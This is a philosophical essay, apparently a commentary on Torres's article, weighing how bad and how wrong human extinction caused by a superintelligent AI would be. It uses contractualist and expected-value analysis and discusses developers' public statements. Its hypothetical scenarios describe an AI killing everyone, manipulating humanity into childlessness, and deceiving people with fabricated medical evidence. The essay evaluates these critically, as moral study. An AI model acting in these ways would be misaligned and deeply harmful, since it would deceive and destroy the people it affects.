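| Persuades everyone to remain childless | Not bad | Very bad, because of Being Extinct | Better than survival, perhaps very good | Depends on whether it deceives them and what its developers knew |
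| Kills everyone violently | Very bad | Very bad, for two reasons | Very bad, then better once everyone is dead | The ASI does, if it is a moral agent; its developers do, if they had no right to take the risk |
| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Very bad if death harms the person who dies, otherwise not bad | Very bad either way | Bad if death harms the person who dies, then better | As for a violent killing |

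Equivalence theorists can hold that a violent extinction could be worse per death than a disaster with survivors, even if Being Extinct adds no badness. Torres points out that in hard times people comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world. People who knew that it was would lose this comfort and might feel a despair that no ordinary catastrophe causes. An instant extinction would spare them this despair.

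Equivalence theorists disagree about the instant killing. Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because when it comes we no longer exist. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him must say that there is nothing bad about an ASI painlessly killing eight billion people without warning. Most people will take this as a reason to reject either Epicurus or the equivalence view. But even someone who accepts this conclusion need not say that the killing is permissible. Under Scanlon's test, a villager can object that she wanted to see her children grow up, and her objection need not be about lost well-being. A strict Epicurean might reply that she will not be there to miss them, so the dispute about death also affects whether the killing is wrong, though less directly than it affects whether the killing is bad.

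For some further-loss theorists, how humanity goes extinct hardly affects how bad the result is. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasts another ten million years. If each missing life counts as much as one early death, the further loss is 62,500 times as great as the loss of eight billion lives. An ASI that killed everyone would then produce an outcome only slightly worse than one that persuaded everyone not to have children, though few of us would think the two differ so little as ways of treating people.

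Pro-extinctionists who want humanity gone for the sake of other living things would gain nothing if the ASI then dismantled the biosphere for raw materials. Torres therefore says that pro-extinctionists would especially welcome extinction by persuasion if the ASI had little other effect on the environment.

### Deontic claims in an evaluative article

Torres focuses on good and bad but repeatedly brings in claims about right and wrong. For example, further-loss theorists may find something very "bad (or wrong)" about our extinction even if there is nothing bad (or wrong) about Going Extinct.

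The section on pro-extinctionism depends on a claim about what is permissible. Torres reports that most pro-extinctionists consider omnicide, the murder of everyone, impermissible. To condemn the ASI's attack, those who think the gain from Being Extinct outweighs eight billion violent deaths need a moral constraint on killing, as Benatar does.

The article lists Jonas's imperative not to destroy the future possibility of human life among further-loss views. This is fair, since Jonas did think the loss would be terrible, but an imperative is a rule about how to act and can't be plotted on a graph of badness. The imperative also fits the case of ASI unusually well, because a government could breach it by licensing the wrong system, long before anybody died.

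Torres names contractualism as an example of a deontic equivalence view but never returns to it. In the discussion of ASI, equivalence theorists consider only how much people suffer and how early they die. To apply contractualism, Torres would have had to identify an act, a principle that permits it, and somebody who ought to have followed a different principle.

### Whose act is it?

An ASI that kills everyone may be a murderer, or it may be no more capable of wrongdoing than the escaped pathogen. To do wrong, a being must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, and intelligence alone does not guarantee that ability. A system might predict perfectly which acts people will call murder and use the prediction only to avoid detection. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be a moral agent and whether it would need to be conscious, but the answer does not change what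 happens to the people it kills.

If the ASI is not a moral agent, the people who made it might be responsible instead. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict or control what it will do, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible for its behaviour, and we cannot hold the machine responsible either. He called this the "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and concluded that none of them could fairly be held responsible for a war crime the weapon committed. If the same reasoning applies to ASI, it could cause human extinction without anyone being to blame.

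This reasoning is less persuasive when the makers know about the gap in advance. Ignorance of what a machine will do excuses people who had no reason to expect danger, but not people who knew they could not control it and switched it on anyway. We can judge their decision to build the ASI without holding them responsible for its decision to kill. The laboratory director is in a similar position, because she could not predict the path of an escaped pathogen but knew from her engineers that the seals leaked.

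Some AI developers may be in her position. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build the technology and the societies that govern it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, developers cannot excuse themselves by saying they had no control over the danger.

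Responsibility for such an extinction would be spread over thousands of people. An investor may have asked no questions, and a regulator may have seen the test results and kept quiet. An engineer who worked on the billing software may have known nothing about the danger. To judge each of them, we need to know what they could have found out, what they could have changed, and how much they would have had to give up to do so.

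People's duties can change while the badness of extinction stays the same. A regulator with no legal power to stop a project has no duty to stop it, though she may have a duty to warn people or to ask for the power. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei wants the US government to have the authority to halt development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. If Congress granted that authority, some officials would have a duty they cannot have now.

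### Risking everyone's life

If a company builds an ASI with, for illustration, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive and a 99% chance of harming nobody, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million. Most likely nobody will die, and Torres's graph will stay at zero. But the company may still have done wrong, like a careless driver who misses somebody only by luck.

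An evaluative theory can cover such cases if it ranks gambles as well as outcomes, most simply by their expected value. Suppose the company's system, if it works, will cure diseases that would otherwise kill 100 million people early. Then 100 million people will die early without the system, compared with an expected 80 million with it. Somebody who counts only early deaths and accepts the maximising principle must conclude that the company should go ahead.

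A further-loss theorist who accepts Sagan's estimate will disagree. A 1% chance of losing 500 trillion future lives amounts to an expected loss of five trillion, far more than the 20 million saved. But the same theorist would have to support building the ASI if it would also protect humanity from other dangers that otherwise had a 2% chance of destroying it, because building it would then halve the risk of extinction.

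#### Judging by prospects

Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk, and Bastian Steuwer notes that the debate is usually between two views. Ex ante contractualists judge each person's objection by the chances she faces before anyone acts, while ex post contractualists judge it by what eventually happens to her.

Johann Frick has defended an ex ante version. If nobody knows who will get the diseases, each person's chance of dying from them is 100 million in 8 billion, or 1.25%. The ASI replaces that with a 1% chance of dying with everyone else. Everybody's prospects improve, so on this version nobody can reasonably object.

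The result is stranger if we know who is ill. A patient who will certainly die without the ASI has a 99% chance of living if the company builds it. A healthy villager faces no danger without the ASI and a 1% chance of death with it. The patient would gain far more than the villager would lose, so her claim is stronger and the company is permitted to build the ASI. Because contractualists do not add different people's claims together, the company would still be permitted to build it if she were the only patient in the world. It could then risk everyone's life to save one person, even though the expected number of deaths is 80 million.

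Critics of the ex ante version object that it could permit policies much riskier than those we now accept, as long as no individual has a strong enough complaint against them. Its defenders might answer that the company would be imposing a risk on the villager but only failing to rescue the patient, and that imposing risks is harder to justify. This answer is plausible, but it relies on more than a comparison of prospects.

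#### Judging by results

Ex post contractualists have a different problem, which is that whether the company acts wrongly depends on luck. If the ASI kills everyone, the villager's death gives her as strong an objection as anyone could have. If it kills nobody, she has suffered no harm to object to. The company cannot know which will happen when it has to decide. Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* that Scanlon's original theory faces this paradox. She thinks the ex ante version escapes it but has equally serious problems, which limit it to a few artificial cases.

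An ex post contractualist could instead give full weight to the objection of anyone who might die, however unlikely her death is. This would condemn the company in advance, but it would also seem to forbid air travel, since plane crashes sometimes kill people on the ground. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends ex post contractualism as a live option and looks for the best way to avoid forbidding such useful activities. One possibility is to allow some risks on condition that those who impose them compensate the victims. An airline can compensate the families of people killed in a crash, but nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation after an extinction, so a theory that permits flying on this condition need not permit the ASI.

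Comparing the ASI with an imaginary vaccine helps separate these views. The vaccine gives each of the eight billion people who take it a 1% chance of dying, independently of everyone else.

| | Vaccine | ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Chance that somebody dies | Almost 100% | 1% |
| Chance that everybody dies | Almost zero | 1% |

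If the benefits are the same, ex ante contractualists and anyone who counts only expected deaths have to treat the vaccine and the ASI alike. Further-loss theorists will think the ASI far worse, because only it could realistically end humanity. For ex post contractualists, the vaccine may be harder to justify, because it will almost certainly have victims with overwhelming objections, whereas the ASI will probably have none. This result is awkward for anyone who hoped contractualism would explain why risking extinction is especially wrong.

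Some contractualists would count the risks people live under as well as the harms they suffer. The villager could then object to the company's gamble even if she survived it, because her life depended on a stranger's bet while the danger lasted. This seems closest to what most people would say about the careless driver. We would still have to decide how much risk is too much. Jonas held that nobody may stake the existence of humanity on a wager, but his rule is hard to follow if the chance of extinction is one in a trillion, or if refusing the wager is also dangerous.

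Future people make little difference to these verdicts, because each of them has at most a tiny claim. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism then AMF*, named after a charity that distributes malaria nets, concludes that contractualists should put the world's poorest people first. That argument is about whom to help, and it does not excuse a company that endangers people already alive, for whom a 1% chance of death is not tiny.

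Some estimates of the real danger are much higher than 1%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* attributes that estimate, which covers the next ten years, to an Anthropic safety researcher. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A 10% chance would mean 800 million expected deaths. These are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and others who have studied the question think they are far too high. But a developer who accepts such an estimate has to justify her work given that risk.

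### Honest and deceptive persuasion

Torres introduces the scenario of universal childlessness by giving the ASI a "superpower" of social manipulation. But when Torres says that equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection, this refers to a case in which people respond to genuinely good philosophical arguments without coercion, which is very different from being manipulated.

In an honest version, the ASI explains Benatar's asymmetry, sets out the best objections to it and answers questions for as long as people have them. In a deceptive version, it fabricates medical evidence that every child born from now on will die in agony, and people believe it and decide to have no children. We can suppose that they never discover the lie and live as long and as contentedly as in the honest version. In both versions, the last person dies 120 years later.

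The consensus view covers only suffering and involuntary early death, and neither the deceptive version nor the honest one involves either. If extinction is bad only to the extent that it involves these harms, the deceptive version is no worse than the honest one, and neither is bad at all. Torres avoids this conclusion by making the verdict depend on the absence of coercion. But a requirement that people choose freely is most naturally understood as a requirement about how to treat them. An equivalence theorist could use it to rank the two versions by saying that deception is bad for the people deceived even if they never find out. The view would then need a longer list of harms than Torres gives.

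A contractualist can easily distinguish the two. People have strong reasons to want to rely on what others tell them, especially about whether to have children, so they could reasonably reject a principle that lets anyone deceive them in this way. If the ASI is not a moral agent, people could raise the same objection against developers who released a system they knew could manipulate the whole world.

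Harder cases lie in between. The ASI might tell no lies but choose the true story most likely to upset each person, or present a sound argument when someone is too tired to resist it. One test is whether it could explain its methods to that person without spoiling their effect. This would usually distinguish an honest teacher from a con man. But because the ASI thinks millions of times faster than we do, we might be unable to check whether its explanation was honest.

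Humanity could also die out without everyone agreeing to it. Torres notes that the population will eventually vanish if fertility stays below replacement, and that estimates of the smallest population able to survive range from 150 to 40,000. Suppose that all but a hundred people accept the ASI's arguments. The hundred have children, but their community is too small and slowly fails. Nobody has killed or deceived them. They could hardly demand that others become parents for their sake, but they did not choose extinction, so it is not "voluntary" for everyone.

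### Vilaça's reply and the case for asking only what is bad

In his 2026 reply to Torres, Vilaça objects to Torres's treatment of the literature, scenarios and labels, including "digital eugenics". Torres claims that bioethicists have not adequately examined extinction by ASI and that philosophers lack a robust framework for doing so. Vilaça answers that nobody can make such a claim without reviewing the literature. His two Google Scholar searches for work on ASI published since 2000 returned 259 and 174 results. He admits that some may be irrelevant, so the numbers alone do not show that Torres is wrong, but he is right that Torres needed to support the claim.

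He also complains that Torres uses two texts by Nick Bostrom to represent transhumanists, and does not explain why the three families of views are the main ones. The first complaint is reasonable. Torres has a better answer to the second, because Being Extinct can only add to the badness of extinction, reduce it or leave it unchanged, and each family corresponds to one of these possibilities.

Vilaça objects to the scenarios because Torres asks readers to imagine an ASI without giving evidence that one is likely. In earlier work, he and Nicholas Agar warned that ASI may be a "charismatic" threat, one that draws attention away from less exciting dangers. They argued that people have a limited capacity for worry and should divide it among threats according to the evidence.

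This is good advice about what to worry about, but it does not refute a conditional judgement. We can agree that an asteroid hitting Paris tomorrow would be terrible without thinking it at all likely. The probability matters only when we ask how much to spend on telescopes. So Vilaça's objection would be much stronger against an article about what people ought to do about ASI. He does not criticise Torres for neglecting that question. He restates the central question as whether it would be good if everyone on Earth were killed, which is also evaluative, and finds the answer unsurprising.

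Torres's choice of question has advantages besides simplicity. It lets us judge the outcome without deciding whether machines can be moral agents, which philosophers may not settle for a long time. It also covers accidents. If careful developers built a system that all the evidence showed to be safe, and it killed everyone because of a flaw that nobody could have found, perhaps nobody did wrong, but something terrible would still have happened. Judging the outcome also helps us decide how careful developers must be, because that depends on how much they could destroy.

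The disadvantage is that the answers have little to do with AI. Replacing the ASI in the second and third scenarios with a pathogen would not change any of the evaluative verdicts. The main exception is an ASI that would be a worthy successor to humanity, a possibility Torres deliberately sets aside. Extinction by ASI differs from other catastrophes mostly because identifiable people are trying to build what might cause it, and some of them say they know the danger.

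### What developers say about going on

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, each published an essay on how to continue building more capable systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling it infeasible appeals to the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. "Undesirable" is a value judgment, based on his view that AI will bring great benefits and that authoritarian states might build it first if democracies stopped.

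A single company may be unable to make the whole industry stop, and if so, it has no duty to do that. But Anthropic can stop its own work, so the appeal to infeasibility doesn't justify continuing it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, describes how the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a system behave as people intend). To justify continuing at all, Amodei has to rely on his claim that stopping would make things worse.

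He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition leaves out the case in which building safely is possible but still has a 1% chance of failing. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. Theories of risk disagree about how small the risks must be before a company may impose them on everyone. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called it "reckless" to build the technology too fast, a criticism of conduct that can be true of a company even if its gamble succeeds.

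OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI, but also proposes that companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company declared it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. She points out that the essay does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one did not. Without these details, we cannot tell whether the company with the 1% chance of disaster would be breaking OpenAI's commitment.

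Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also spoken in purely evaluative terms. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes him as saying that it "would be very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four. But a storm can be very bad without anyone acting wrongly, and in this remark he does not say which of these parties, if any, would be.

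Amodei's case for taking part is that a careful company can improve the whole industry, because rivals copy its safeguards to compete for staff and customers. To use invented figures, if careless companies alone would create a 3% risk of extinction and a careful competitor would reduce it to 2%, its entry would reduce expected deaths from 240 million to 160 million. Ana may not murder one person to prevent two other murders, because she would be sacrificing her victim for the safety of others. The careful company's entry would sacrifice nobody, since it lowers everyone's own risk, so ex ante contractualists and maximisers who count only expected deaths could both approve of it.

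The argument fails if the careful company makes its rivals hurry. If its entry raises the risk to 4%, then by the same reasoning, it would be wrong to enter. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are badly inadequate. He also complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

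The comparison also leaves out the possibility of all the companies stopping together. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, has urged the industry to question whether superintelligence has to come at all, not only how to make it safe. If the companies and their governments could agree not to build it, the careful company's 2% would have to be compared with not building it, as well as with its rivals' 3%. The villager could object to both companies' risks, and she could ask the careful company how hard it had tried to get an agreement before using the lack of one as its excuse.
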